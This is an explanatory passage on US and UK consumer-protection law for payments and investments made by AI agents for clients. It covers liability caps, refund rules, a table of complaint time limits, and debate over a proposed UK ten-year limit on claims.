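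US law caps a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent with permission to use the card probably has at least apparent authority, even if it spends too much. The customer can still dispute a charge for something that never arrived or differed from what the seller agreed to supply. Regulation E's protections for electronic transfers don't cover payments made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker, so they won't help with bad trades.

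Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a bank must normally refund a customer by the end of the next business day if she didn't consent to a payment in the way she had agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the right credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. But if she agreed that the agent could make payments without further approval, the bank has a good argument that she consented to the disputed payment. Such cases are hard to settle because the payment record doesn't match her instructions.

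The UK also requires banks to reimburse many people whom scammers trick into sending money. An agent's own mistake is not a scam, but it is less clear what should happen when a fraudster deceives the agent without the customer's knowledge.

### Claims that arrive late

| Claim | Usual time limit | Effect of late discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised US bank payment | Report within 60 days of the statement to avoid liability for later ones | Extra time only for reasons such as a hospital stay |
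| Unauthorised UK payment | 13 months after the payment | Generally none |
| FINRA arbitration | Six years after the event | None |
| US federal securities fraud | Two years after discovery | No claim more than five years after the violation |
| UK ombudsman | Six years after the event | Three years from when she knew, or should have known, if that is later |

The UK ombudsman's time limit is the most generous for delayed harm. Suppose a British client learns in December 2037 that her agent put her savings into a needlessly expensive fund in December 2026. She has until December 2040 to complain, unless the firm shows that she should have noticed earlier. FINRA's limit would have expired in December 2032.

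The UK government wants to add a limit of ten years from the act or omission, with exceptions that the FCA could define, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27*. The same client would then lose her claim in December 2036, a year before she knew she had one. The bill was still in the House of Commons in late November 2026 (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

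Supporters of the limit want certainty for firms, and decisions do become harder to judge fairly as records disappear and staff leave. Lost records are less of a problem when an agent made the decision, since a good log can preserve the facts for decades at little cost. One member of the House of Lords called the limit "a regressive step" and asked how people could learn of events that others try to hide (Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*). An exception for harm that the client could not reasonably have discovered would answer most of this objection.

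Our client should complain in writing as soon as she suspects a problem, even if she can't yet calculate her loss. The broker may need months to investigate, so she should also ask it to agree in writing that this time won't count against her.
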